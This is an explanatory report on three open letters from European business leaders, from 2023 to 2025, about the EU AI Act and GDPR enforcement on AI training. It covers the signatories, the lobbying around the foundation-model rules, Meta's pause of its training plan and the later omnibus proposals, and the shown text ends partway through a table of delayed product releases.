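# European executives' open letters on EU AI rules and competitiveness, 2023 to 2025

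## Which EU rules were the letters about, and who signed them?

Between 2023 and 2025, groups of business leaders published three open letters about how the European Union (EU) regulates artificial intelligence (AI). In June 2023 more than 150 signatories objected to the draft AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. In September 2024 a group that Meta had brought together complained about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and how national regulators applied it to companies training AI models. In July 2025 the leaders of some 50 companies and associations asked the EU to postpone the AI Act's main obligations by two years. Each group argued that the rules were making Europe less competitive, but none opposed regulation altogether. The 2023 signatories wanted safety tests before the release of new models, those of 2024 wanted data regulators to decide faster and more consistently, and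 those of 2025 accepted that AI must face "simplified and practical regulation".

### How the EU makes and amends a regulation

Both laws are regulations. The Belgian Foreign Ministry explains that an EU regulation is a binding law that applies across the whole Union, whereas a directive sets a goal and leaves each country to pass its own laws to meet it.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the proposal. The European Parliament, which represents citizens, and the Council of the European Union, which represents the national governments, then decide on it as equals. Each works out the changes it wants, and their negotiators meet informally with the Commission, in meetings known as trilogues, to settle their differences. A trilogue deal has no force by itself, since Parliament and Council still have to agree on an identical text, as Del Monte notes in *Understanding trilogue*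 (2025). The procedure allows up to three rounds, or readings, but more than 85% of laws pass by the beginning of the second, according to the Council's *The ordinary legislative procedure*.

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. According to European Sources Online, the Council settled its position on 6 December 2022 and Parliament on 14 June 2023, negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023, and the two institutions endorsed it in March and May 2024. The law entered into force on 1 August 2024. The 2023 letter came out sixteen days after Parliament's vote, just as the trilogues were starting and the text could still change considerably.

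The Northern Ireland Assembly's *The EU law-making process* (2024) explains that a law that has entered into force has legal effect only from its date of application, which its own text sets, and that the interval gives governments time to prepare. The "clock-stop" that the 2025 signatories wanted is a law that postpones this date for obligations already adopted. The Commission can adjust some details of the AI Act, such as the list of high-risk uses, through secondary legislation, but a new application date requires a new proposal that must pass through Parliament and Council. The 2025 signatories addressed only the Commission because only it could start that process.

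The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, took this route when it postponed the high-risk rules. The Commission proposed it in November 2025. According to the Council of the European Union (2026), Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council made its decision on 29 June. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk obligations would have applied.

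### What the AI Act regulates, and when

The AI Act mostly regulates AI by what people use it for. In its overview of the law, the European Commission distinguishes four levels of risk. The Act bans practices at the highest level, such as social scoring, scraping the internet for facial images to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

High-risk systems are legal but subject to most of the Act's obligations. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, or is itself such a product, as some medical software is. It can also be high-risk because it serves one of the uses in the Act's Annex III, which spans eight areas, including education, hiring, access to credit, policing and migration. The company that develops such a system (the "provider") must put it through a conformity assessment before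 selling it. The provider must show, among other things, that it manages risks, trains on suitable data, keeps logs and documentation, allows for human oversight, and meets requirements on accuracy and cybersecurity. A company that only uses the system (the "deployer") has lighter duties. It must follow the instructions, assign someone to oversee the system and monitor how it runs. Many of the retailers, insurers and manufacturers that signed the letters would often be deployers, though a carmaker or an aircraft maker can easily be a provider too.

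The next level down carries transparency duties. People should know when they are talking to a chatbot, and providers of generative AI must make its output identifiable as artificial. Everything else, from spam filters to video games, carries no new obligations, and the Commission says the vast majority of AI systems now in use in the EU fall into this group.

General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, have their own rules. In 2023 they were still called foundation models in the debate. The rules apply to the model itself, however it is later used, and the 2023 organisers objected mainly to this departure from regulating by use. According to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, providers must document the model, pass information to the companies that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the largest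 models have further duties. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps), and its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack. Fines reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaching the general-purpose rules, and €35 million or 7% for banned practices, whichever is higher.

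The legislators staggered all this. Under the original timetable, the bans applied from 2 February 2025 and the general-purpose rules from 2 August 2025, although the Commission could not enforce the latter until a year later. Most of the remaining law, including the Annex III high-risk rules and the transparency duties, was to follow on 2 August 2026, and the rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products on 2 August 2027. (The AI omnibus has since moved the two high-risk dates to December 2027 and August 2028.)

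In practice, a company's duties under the Act depend heavily on two sets of documents outside it. The Act sets out what a high-risk system must achieve and leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards. A provider that follows them gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume its system complies unless there is evidence to the contrary. The standards are voluntary, but the Commission calls them "decisive for legal certainty". In May 2023 it asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them. The deadline later became August 2025, and the two bodies missed it.

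A code of practice does a similar job for general-purpose models. It is voluntary, and providers that sign it can use it to show compliance. Independent experts drafted it with nearly 1,000 stakeholders taking part. The experts were due to finish in May 2025. They published the code on 10 July, according to Malta's Information and Data Protection Commissioner in *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies*. The signatories of the 2025 letter were therefore right that guidance was missing when the letter appeared on 3 July. Model providers had no final code thirty days before their first obligations, and developers of high-risk systems had no complete set of standards thirteen months before theirs.

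### What the GDPR asks of anyone who trains a model

The GDPR has applied since 2018 and covers any use of personal data, including training AI models on text or pictures that people have posted publicly. A developer needs at least one of six legal grounds, which Fraunhofer FOKUS lists in *GDPR Article 6*. Consent is one of them, but a company that gathers material from millions of people can hardly ask each one, so the argument is usually about whether it can rely on "legitimate interest". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national regulators, described the test for this ground in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The developer must name a lawful, specific and real interest, such as building a conversational assistant. It must also show that it needs the data and has no less intrusive way to achieve the same purpose. Finally, the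 rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the interest, which depends partly on whether they could reasonably expect this use of their data. Those people may also object, as Ireland's Data Protection Commission sets out in *The right to object to processing of personal data*, and the company must then stop using their data unless it can demonstrate compelling grounds to continue. If someone could realistically extract personal data from the trained model, the GDPR continues to apply to it, and unlawful training may make later use of the model unlawful as well.

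Almost every step of that test requires judgement about the facts of a case, and each country's data protection authority makes that judgement separately. Regulators can therefore change what the GDPR means for AI developers without legislators amending the text. The 2024 signatories asked for this kind of change. The EDPB adopted its opinion three months after their letter, in response to questions from the Irish authority, which had told the board that national authorities had no harmonised position.

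### The three letters side by side

The most reliable evidence on who organised the 2023 letter is a Reuters report in which Mukherjee (2023) named three people: Cédric O, a former French digital minister; Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, founding partner of the venture capital firm La Famiglia; and René Obermann, the chairman of Airbus. O spoke to Reuters on the record as an organiser, and all three names are on the letter. Börje Ekholm, chief executive of the telecoms company Ericsson, signed the 2024 letter, which Ericsson's *Open letter* (2024) describes as "coordinated by Meta". The EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition led by the investment firm General Catalyst, organised the 2025 letter and published it on its website. The coalition started in February 2025 with more than 60 companies, as Eunews reported in *EU AI Champions* (2025).

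| | 2023 letter | 2024 letter | 2025 letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 30 June 2023 | 19 September 2024 | 3 July 2025 |
| Organiser | Cédric O, Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, René Obermann | Meta | EU AI Champions Initiative |
| Addressee | Representatives of the Commission, the European Council and Parliament | No named addressee; an appeal to European policymakers and regulators | Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Commissioners Virkkunen, Séjourné and Dombrovskis |
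| Signatories | 163 names | 49 names | About 50 at publication, 58 later |
| Law criticised | Draft AI Act, above all its rules for foundation models | GDPR, as data protection authorities applied it to AI training | AI Act, both high-risk and general-purpose rules |
| Main request | Put only broad principles into law and leave the detail to an expert regulator | Quick, clear and consistent decisions that let developers train on European data | Postpone the main obligations by two years |

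Shin (2023), in *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a ‘critical productivity gap’*, described the 2023 letter as addressed to Parliament, which was its main target but only one of its addressees. The signatories of the 2024 letter were concerned about access to data, according to Nils Rauer, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Let data be used to train AI, EU urged*. Readers could easily mistake that letter for another attack on the AI Act, which had entered into force seven weeks earlier, but Rauer pointed out that it was not meant to challenge that law.

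### Who signed

Three people signed all three letters: Philippe Corrot, who runs the software company Mirakl; Matthieu Rouif of the photo-editing company Photoroom; and Maurice Lévy of the advertising group Publicis. Of the 58 people who signed the 2025 letter, 20 had also signed in 2023, including Arthur Mensch of the French AI developer Mistral, Alexandre Bompard of the retailer Carrefour and Christian Bruch of Siemens Energy. The 2024 signatories were a rather different group. Only six of them had signed in 2023, and only Corrot, Rouif and Lévy signed again in 2025.

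Zu Fürstenberg is the strongest link between the 2023 and 2025 letters. She co-organised the first, then signed the second and the EU AI Champions Initiative's mission statement on that coalition's behalf. The two letters can fairly be treated as successive efforts by one network. Meta's 2024 letter drew on a different network. Its signatories included Mark Zuckerberg, Daniel Ek of Spotify, Christian Klein of SAP, several Italian industrialists, university researchers, and staff of think tanks such as the Tony Blair Institute. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, signed both the 2023 letter and Meta's. Mistral's three founders signed the 2023 letter, but none signed Meta's.

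Not all the signatories were executives, and a signature did not always commit a company. The 2023 *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission* was also signed by two professors, several investors and members of business-owning families. Airbus's chairman, Obermann, and two board members signed that letter, while its chief executive, Guillaume Faury, signed in 2025. The heads of Deutsche Telekom, Orange and Renault signed in 2023 but not in 2025. Some companies reported to be in the organising coalition did not sign either. The Decoder, in *ASML, Airbus and Mistral call for postponement of EU AI law* (2025), counted SAP and Spotify among the coalition's members, but neither company is on the 2025 letter.

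Siemens's chief executive, Roland Busch, and its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, signed in 2023. The 2025 Champions list includes Siemens Energy, a separate company, but not Siemens. Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP* reported shortly afterwards that Busch had refused to sign a letter asking for postponement because it did not go far enough. The article mentions Google and Meta as senders of that letter, and neither is on the Champions list, so Busch may have meant another appeal from the same weeks. Either way, his absence in 2025 is not evidence that he had come to support the AI Act.

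Reports also differ on the size of the 2025 group. SiliconANGLE repeated the Financial Times's figure of 44 chief executives in *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025). heise online reported 46 companies, forums and associations in *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*, while Quinn counted 49 business leaders in *Tech Leaders Call to ‘Stop the Clock’ on EU AI Act*. The list RCR Wireless News printed in *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* has 50 entries, made up of 46 companies and four associations or initiatives, including the organiser.

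The totals therefore differ partly because reporters counted different things and partly because some organisations signed late. The organisers' page now shows 58 names, including eight that were missing from the July list: Photoroom, Autone, Circus, CM.com, Freepik, TNG Technology Consulting, the Dutch Startup Association and the aerospace and defence association ASD. Rouif of Photoroom thus became one of the three people on every letter only after the first reports had appeared. The figure of 44 probably reflects a still earlier version of the list, though the Financial Times may have counted only chief executives.

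Sources also disagree on how many signed the 2024 letter, though the discrepancy is smaller. The signed copy of *Europe needs regulatory certainty on AI* has 49 names, and Pinsent Masons gave the same number. MediaPost's *Criteo, Ericsson, Meta, Others Sign Open Letter To EU On AI Regulation* attributed Meta's letter, which had run as an advertisement in the Financial Times, to four named companies and 55 others. Ericsson's copy contains a sentence on economic growth that the signed copy lacks, so more than one version circulated, and the higher count may come from another version.

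## What did the 2023 letter object to, and did its predictions come true?

Parliament wrote the rules for foundation models that the 2023 signatories opposed. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Parliament's two lead negotiators on the law, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, suggested treating systems like it as high-risk. Parliament later dropped the idea and wrote a separate article, 28b, for foundation models, according to *Byte by byte* (2023), a study by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying.

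Under Article 28b, developers would have had to show regulators the reasonably foreseeable risks of their models to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Krempl and Hahn explained in *Business Leaders Sound the Alarm* that developers would also have had to reduce those risks where necessary. Developers of generative models would have had to disclose that content was AI-generated and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. These requirements would have applied regardless of what customers later did with the model.

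### What the signatories argued

*Artificial Intelligence*, the 2023 letter, predicted that heavy regulation of foundation models "regardless of their use cases" would burden the companies that develop or use them with disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks. It warned that innovative companies could then move abroad and investors could withdraw their money from European models, which would result in a "critical productivity gap" between Europe and the United States.

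The signatories gave no figures or dates, so their prediction is hard to test. The last step in their argument is the weakest, because losing AI developers would not by itself open a productivity gap. A country can become more productive by using models that others have built. The loss would do more damage to what the signatories called technological sovereignty, since Europe would depend on foreign suppliers.

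The signatories wanted generative AI to be regulated. They wrote that developers should owe a duty of care, label AI-generated content in a standard way and test new models for safety before introducing them, and that these requirements "must be enforced". Krempl and Hahn reported that the signatories considered self-regulation sufficient for this, but the letter does not contain that claim. The signatories objected to fixing detailed rules in law when "we know very little about the real risks". They wanted the law to state broad principles, and a dedicated EU body of experts to apply and continually adapt them in dialogue with business. They also wanted a transatlantic framework that would create a legally binding level playing field.

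### How officials and researchers replied

Tudorache rejected the letter at once. He told Reuters, "I am convinced they have not carefully read the text," and blamed a few people with a vested interest for provoking the others, according to The Next Web's *European companies hate the EU’s new AI rules* (2023). Information Age's *EU AI Act met with claims of stifled innovation* reports that he also accused the signatories of undermining Europe's lead in AI regulation. The Commission reacted angrily too, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023).

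Tudorache said that the draft provided for industry-led standards and a light regime that required transparency and "nothing else". He understated its requirements, because Article 28b also obliged developers to assess and reduce risks. A Stanford University study that Corporate Europe Observatory cites found that providers largely did not meet Parliament's requirements, and that many scored especially low on disclosing copyrighted data and energy use. The signatories were therefore right that the rules would apply regardless of use and that developers would have to change their practices, but they offered no evidence that the cost would be disproportionate.

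Researchers outside the negotiations disagreed about the effect on innovation. Francine Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the ethics of AI, defended the Act in Fortune as protection for the people AI affects, and thought innovation was more likely to suffer without it. Georg Ringe, a law professor at the University of Hamburg, worried about start-ups. Large companies had "an armada of lawyers", he said, while small ones might hesitate to do anything, or to do it in Europe. He added that regulating first can be an advantage if other countries copy the rules, as many did with the GDPR.

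### Mistral's interest in the outcome

Critics soon pointed to the French developer Mistral, whose three founders had all signed the letter. Cédric O, one of the letter's organisers, also signed, and the list of signatories describes him only as a former secretary of state. The chair of a French parliamentary inquiry said at a hearing, transcribed in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), that O had become a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral in April 2023, through his consulting firm, and had advised it on public affairs until February 2024. Article 28b would have covered the kind of model Mistral was building, so O was criticising rules in which he had a direct financial interest, and the letter did not disclose it.

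Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) called Cédric O Mistral's main lobbyist and noted that in 2022, as secretary of state, he had said "we need more regulation". According to the same article, the French transparency authority had forbidden him to lobby his former government colleagues. PYMNTS reported that, in the French Senate, Catherine Morin-Desailly accused O and Mistral of influencing the government's position to weaken the law.

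O told the inquiry under oath in May 2026 that his positions had not changed at all, that he had always thought Europe too cautious about innovation, and that the provisions he objected to had entered the text in September 2023, after he left government. The letter attacked rules Parliament had adopted in June, so the September date cannot be right for those provisions. But Parliament wrote Article 28b after O left office in May 2022, so he could consistently favour regulation in 2022 and oppose this article a year later.

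His stake is a good reason to discount his warnings about cost. But it does not explain why executives from the hotel group Accor or the food company Dr. Oetker signed, since those companies are far more likely to buy models than to build them. Tudorache may have been right that a few people with an interest persuaded the rest, but he offered no evidence.

### From Article 28b to a compute threshold

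The dispute over foundation models put the whole law at risk that autumn. In September, fifteen associations led by CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, urged negotiators to regulate only high-risk applications, not the underlying technology. In October, the negotiators considered a new tier for "very capable" models, with regular checks by independent auditors. Microsoft argued for covering only the most capable models, while Google wanted negotiators to reject the tier.

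France then led the opposition to binding rules, with support from Germany and Italy. *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), the three governments' joint paper of 18 November, acknowledged the need for comprehensive AI regulation but proposed only "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, as reported in Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Developers would describe each model's capabilities and limits in a document called a model card, and a governance body could check how they did so. Sanctions would come only after systematic breaches and an impact assessment. A Parliament official called the paper "a declaration of war", according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023).

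Industry groups backed the three governments. In DigitalEurope's *Joint statement* (2023), published on 23 November, digital trade associations supported limiting the foundation-model rules to transparency and argued that nobody could measure whether a model was "very capable". Another letter from that autumn, *Joint letter from European industry players*, sought to confine the rules to general-purpose systems in high-risk applications and called it unworkable to require external testing of every model regardless of risk.

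The lobbying reflected a disagreement about who can best prevent harm. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, compared foundation models to the programming language C in a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced. He argued that governments ban malware written in C but not the language itself. Philipp Hacker, a law professor who had signed the June letter, disagreed in Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023). He argued that a developer can fix a flaw in its model once, whereas the companies that build on the model would have to fix it a thousand times. Hacker's argument is stronger for flaws that every product inherits, such as weak security, and Mensch's is stronger for harms that depend on what a particular product does.

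In December 2023 the negotiators agreed on two tiers of duties, with the heavier tier applying by default to models whose training took more than 10^25 operations. Training compute is a rough proxy for capability, and developers can calculate it in advance. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a fragment of text) processed. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

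Few models were that large at the time. Hacker counted GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini and one or two others, while Corporate Europe Observatory counted only GPT-4. Hacker thought the threshold was far too high and the basic tier "too toothless". Two days after the deal, Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B, a much smaller model that matched or beat GPT-3.5 on many benchmarks. To Hacker, this suggested that developers could get around a compute threshold by making smaller models better. O still objects to the threshold, but for a different reason. He told the 2026 inquiry that it applies equally to a model that studies clouds for the weather service and to one that powers products for children. He also said, incorrectly, that developers above the threshold must request an authorisation. The Act requires them to notify the Commission and manage the risks, but not to get its permission.

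No source shows that the open letter caused the retreat from Article 28b. Corporate Europe Observatory credits lobbying by Mistral and its German counterpart Aleph Alpha, based on evidence of private access to governments. Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. Stanislas Polu of the French start-up Dust, who had signed the letter, wrote after a dinner with President Macron that he had said something one week and seen the state announce a decision based on it the next. Other companies had also made the letter's main argument before it was published. Microsoft told the Commission in March 2023 to regulate applications rather than technology, and OpenAI had made the same case before it released ChatGPT.

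### The letter's proposals in the final Act

The signatories lost on the principle of regulating only uses, but they got at least part of most of their other proposals.

| What the signatories wanted | Outcome | What the final Act does |
|---|---|---|
| No heavy rules for models regardless of use | Partly met | Keeps duties for all general-purpose models, but reserves the heavy ones for the largest |
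| A duty of care in development | Partly met | Makes all providers document their models, but only those of the largest assess and reduce risks |
| Standard labelling of AI content | Largely met | Makes providers of generative AI mark its output as artificial |
| Safety testing before release | Partly met | Requires evaluation only of models with systemic risk |
| Only broad principles in law | Partly met | Sets binding duties with fines, but leaves much detail to a code of practice |
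| A dedicated EU body of experts | Partly met | Gives supervision of these models to the AI Office, a part of the Commission, which independent experts advise |
| Continual adaptation | Partly met | Lets the Commission change the compute threshold, while new duties need new legislation |
| Dialogue with business | Met | Provides for companies to take part in drafting the code of practice |
| A binding transatlantic framework | Not met | Binds American companies that offer models in the EU, but not what they do elsewhere |

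The final Act requires less safety testing than the signatories wanted. They called for testing of new models in general, with no exception for smaller ones. Hacker criticised the negotiators for not requiring basic safety measures for every foundation model. The two European developers with the most at stake were satisfied. Mensch called the final Act "perfectly manageable for us", and Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, said it was "fine".

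### Did developers and investors leave?

Mistral had raised €105 million four weeks after its founding, before the letter appeared. By the end of 2023 it had raised another $450 million at a valuation of $2 billion, according to DailyAI's *The rise of the French AI startup, Mistral*. In *Préserver Mistral AI*, a 2025 parliamentary question about a possible takeover by Apple, the French member of parliament Chikirou put its value at nearly €5.8 billion. Mensch gave a figure of €12 billion in May 2026. In September 2026 Mistral announced in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* that it had raised another €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, over ten times its valuation at the end of 2023.

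The company has also stayed in France. Mensch testified to the same inquiry as O (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). He said that Mistral had 1,000 employees, was spending €1 billion on research and development that year and was training its new generation of models in France. About three quarters of its revenue came from Europe.

But much of the money came from outside Europe. Early backers included the American firms Andreessen Horowitz and Salesforce. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Samsung led the 2026 round and the Commission's own Scaleup Europe Fund co-led it. Mensch told the inquiry that venture capital funds held less than 30% of the company, and that he would gladly have accepted European funds but there were none. He turns down takeover approaches and intends to list the company on a stock exchange eventually. So investors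 did not desert Mistral, but Europe still depends on foreign capital to finance its best-known developer.

Aleph Alpha did less well. In late 2023 it announced a $500 million investment to build European language models, but in 2024 it stopped trying to compete with the largest developers and concentrated on helping companies and governments use AI. Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, started in Freiburg in 2024, after the negotiators had agreed on the Act, and raised $300 million at a valuation of $3.25 billion in December 2025. At his hearing, O mentioned a start-up that Yann LeCun, one of the 2023 signatories, had recently founded and that had raised about €1 billion within weeks. O doubted that European investors could supply the €15 billion he expected LeCun to need next.

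Before any developer had to comply, a 2023 study cited by Hacker forecast that compliance would account for about 1% of total development costs for models trained with around 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold. Hacker concluded that even Mistral and Aleph Alpha could afford basic safety standards.

Mensch's testimony gives a rough check. Mistral's compliance team has five people, who also deal with the GDPR and copyright. Even at €200,000 each, they would cost €1 million a year, or 0.1% of the research budget. This excludes outside lawyers and the time engineers spend on testing and documentation, so the true share is higher, but it would have to be many times higher to threaten the company. Neither figure covers liability, the other burden the signatories warned about.

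The burden may be harder on new companies. Mensch said Mistral was big enough to manage it, but that it frightens would-be founders and Europe is losing many of them to the United States. He gave no numbers. O asked whether anyone could have founded Mistral after the AI Act. Black Forest Labs and LeCun's company suggest that well-known researchers can still start such companies, though they are weak evidence about founders with less money or reputation.

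Neither man now puts the AI Act first among Europe's problems. O told the inquiry that the main obstacle was money. According to Bertuzzi (2025), Mensch said in March 2025 that the law was "in a workable state" and named Europe's fragmented market and companies' lack of ambition in adopting AI as major challenges.

The signatories' prediction was about Parliament's text, though, which never became law. Investors in Mistral from 2024 onwards knew it would face the lighter two-tier rules. The Commission could not enforce even those until August 2026, so most of this funding came before any real pressure to comply. Worldwide investment in AI developers and European demand for alternatives to American suppliers could also have outweighed a considerable regulatory cost. Article 28b of Parliament's text would have required every new developer to assess and reduce risks from its first model onwards.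 Some founders might have gone to the United States or never started, and the funding figures for existing companies cannot be used to estimate how many.

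## What did the 2024 letter organised by Meta want from data protection authorities?

The 2024 signatories complained about the GDPR, not the AI Act. In *Europe needs regulatory certainty on AI*, they wrote that interventions by data protection authorities had created "huge uncertainty" about which data developers could use. They argued that Europe would therefore miss out on open models, which anyone can download and modify free of charge, and on multimodal models, which handle text, images and speech. They also argued that models trained without European data would fail to "understand or reflect European knowledge, culture or languages".

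The signatories wanted quick and consistent decisions that would let developers train AI on European data, and hoped to get them through a "modern interpretation" of the GDPR. Speed and consistency alone would not have satisfied them, since a uniform ban on training would also be consistent.

### Meta's pause in June 2024

In March 2024 Meta told the Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator in the EU, that it planned to train its language model on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. From 22 May it sent more than two billion notifications and emails about the plan, with a link to an objection form, according to *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* by Meta's Fratta (2024).

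On 6 June the Austrian privacy group noyb (2024) complained to authorities in eleven countries and asked them to stop Meta's plan before it took effect on 26 June. It argued that Meta had no legitimate interest that outweighed users' rights, since the EU's Court of Justice had already rejected that ground for Meta's advertising. It also called the objection form deliberately complicated and said Meta's privacy policy set no limit on what the "AI technology" might be. noyb read the policy as covering private data going back to 2007, whereas Meta and the Irish regulator described the plan as using only public content.

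Meta paused the training plan on 14 June. It blamed a request from the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC), made on behalf of other European regulators, while the DPC welcomed "the decision by Meta" in *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024). No authority had formally banned the training. In noyb's account, the DPC had first approved the plan and then reversed itself under pressure from the other regulators. The DPC later said that it had found problems when it reviewed the plan. Meta stopped twelve days before the start date, after three months of consultation. This is the best example of the unpredictability the signatories complained about.

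Meta then held back its assistant, Meta AI, because without local data it would offer Europeans only "a second-rate experience". In July, Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that Meta would also withhold its upcoming multimodal Llama models from the EU, citing an "unpredictable" regulatory environment. The Decoder reported that the text-only version of Llama 3 remained available.

ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* noted that the United Kingdom was due to get the models despite its similar data protection law. Meta also resumed its plans to train AI there in September after promising an easier opt-out, although the British regulator had not approved them. The UK has almost the same law as the EU but a single regulator, so the contrast fits the signatories' complaint about fragmentation.

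### Was the letter more than lobbying for Meta?

Scott Wallsten of the Technology Policy Institute found the letter vague and noted that Meta was the only big name in AI to sign it. Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign, according to GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws*. Open and multimodal models were Meta's priorities. A longer version of the letter, which heise online quoted, promoted Meta's assistant as on track to become the most used in the world. Ericsson, whose chief executive signed, would not tell Fortune what problems the rules caused the company.

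The signatories gave no example of two conflicting decisions, but such conflicts existed. Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group told GZERO that national authorities, such as the Dutch and the French, had reached slightly different conclusions on web scraping, the automated copying of material from websites. Even Max Schrems, who chairs noyb, said the signatories were "absolutely right that there are conflicting views" (Meyer, 2024, *Mark Zuckerberg says Europe needs more consistent AI regulation*). He added that some of the authorities' guidelines showed no understanding of how language models work.

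The privacy group noyb argued that Meta could launch AI in Europe whenever it liked if it asked users for consent. Meta answered that legitimate interest with an opt-out was the most appropriate legal basis for using public data at the scale that training requires, and that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data. Consent is more practical for Meta than for a company that scrapes the web, because Meta can ask every user who logs in. But an opt-in system would probably include far fewer people than an opt-out system, and users cannot consent for other people who appear in their posts.

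Meyer reported that X stopped training AI on Europeans' personal data and LinkedIn never started, yet both continued to offer their AI in Europe. The GDPR therefore left Meta free to launch its products without European training data, but Meta decided they were not worth launching that way.

### The Board's opinion and Meta's restart

The Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion in early September 2024, about two weeks before the letter, so the letter cannot have prompted the request. The Board's December opinion accepted that legitimate interest can justify training AI models. It gave the signatories more consistency by setting common criteria for all the authorities, but it did not decide any company's case or give general permission for training.

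Meta revised its plan in response and began training on 27 May 2025, eleven and a half months after the pause. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), Meta had by then simplified the objection form, given users longer notice, and added measures to remove identifying details and filter both the training data and the model's output. The delay therefore gave users some protection. The Norwegian Consumer Council, Forbrukerrådet (2025), still objected that people who had posted years earlier could not have expected this use. It also objected that Meta treated 27 May as a deadline for objections, although the GDPR lets people object at any time.

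A German consumer association sought an injunction to stop the training, but the Cologne Higher Regional Court refused it on 23 May 2025. After a preliminary examination, the court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest, that no less intrusive means would work as well, and that users could protect themselves by objecting or making their posts private. The ruling settled only an urgent application and does not bind courts in other countries.

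The authorities have continued to work out the details. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a July 2026 draft for public consultation, advises developers to filter out certain kinds of data and skip websites that clearly oppose scraping. Developers might not have to inform each person individually if that would take disproportionate effort. The draft covers data from outside sources, so it does not settle what a platform may do with its own users' posts. For large technology companies based in Ireland, much still depends on voluntary talks with the Data Protection Commission before a launch. The commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) compares these talks to a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial.

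### The data omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission went further than the signatories had asked and proposed to amend the GDPR itself. EU governments agreed on their version of the proposal, known as the data omnibus, on 21 October 2026. Its new Article 88bis would state that companies may process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent.

*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the conditions. The developer must still weigh its interests against those of the people concerned. Safeguards and the right to object apply to all processing for AI, whatever its legal ground. Sensitive data, such as health records, may enter the training material only incidentally. A company that finds such data must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties.

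noyb's *AI* (2026) calls this a "digital expropriation". It argues that the article would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful, that the safeguards merely repeat duties companies already have, and that American companies with decades of stored data would benefit most. Its point about the safeguards is fair. "Automatically lawful" goes too far if Cornelißen is right that the balancing test survives, though courts might well take the new article as a signal to favour developers. On Cornelißen's reading, the article would mostly confirm what the Board and the Cologne court already accept, and national authorities would still weigh each case themselves, which is where their differences arose.

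Business lawyers have doubts too. Lokke Moerel of the law firm Morrison & Foerster wrote that the Commission's original proposals on AI training "miss the mark" (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). In a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services, 64% opposed letting companies use personal data for AI without consent and 20% supported it (Kitson, 2026, *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*). The sample is small and covers one industry, but the change is meant to simplify these professionals' work.

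According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, but noyb counted Germany among the supporters. Germany had earlier proposed exempting whole groups of companies from the GDPR, so it was hardly defending strict privacy rules. Spain wanted companies to keep justifying any use of real data, while Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected to singling out one technology in a law that applies equally to all technologies.

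Parliament is further from agreement. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that its two lead negotiators, Marina Kaljurand and Aura Salla, were working through more than 1,500 amendments in October. Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, rules out compromises on data protection. Salla, from the centre-right, believes Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can start only then. In late November 2026 the change was still a proposal.

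### Which AI products reached Europe late?

Fortune's *Spotify, Meta and others blast EU’s decision-making on AI and data privacy* (2024) noted that, before the letter, Google had delayed AI tools in the EU and Meta had delayed its social network Threads there. The companies' reasons for such delays varied, and some had nothing to do with the GDPR.

| Product | First release elsewhere | Release in the EU | Reason for the delay |
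|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | Irish regulator wanted more information on data protection |
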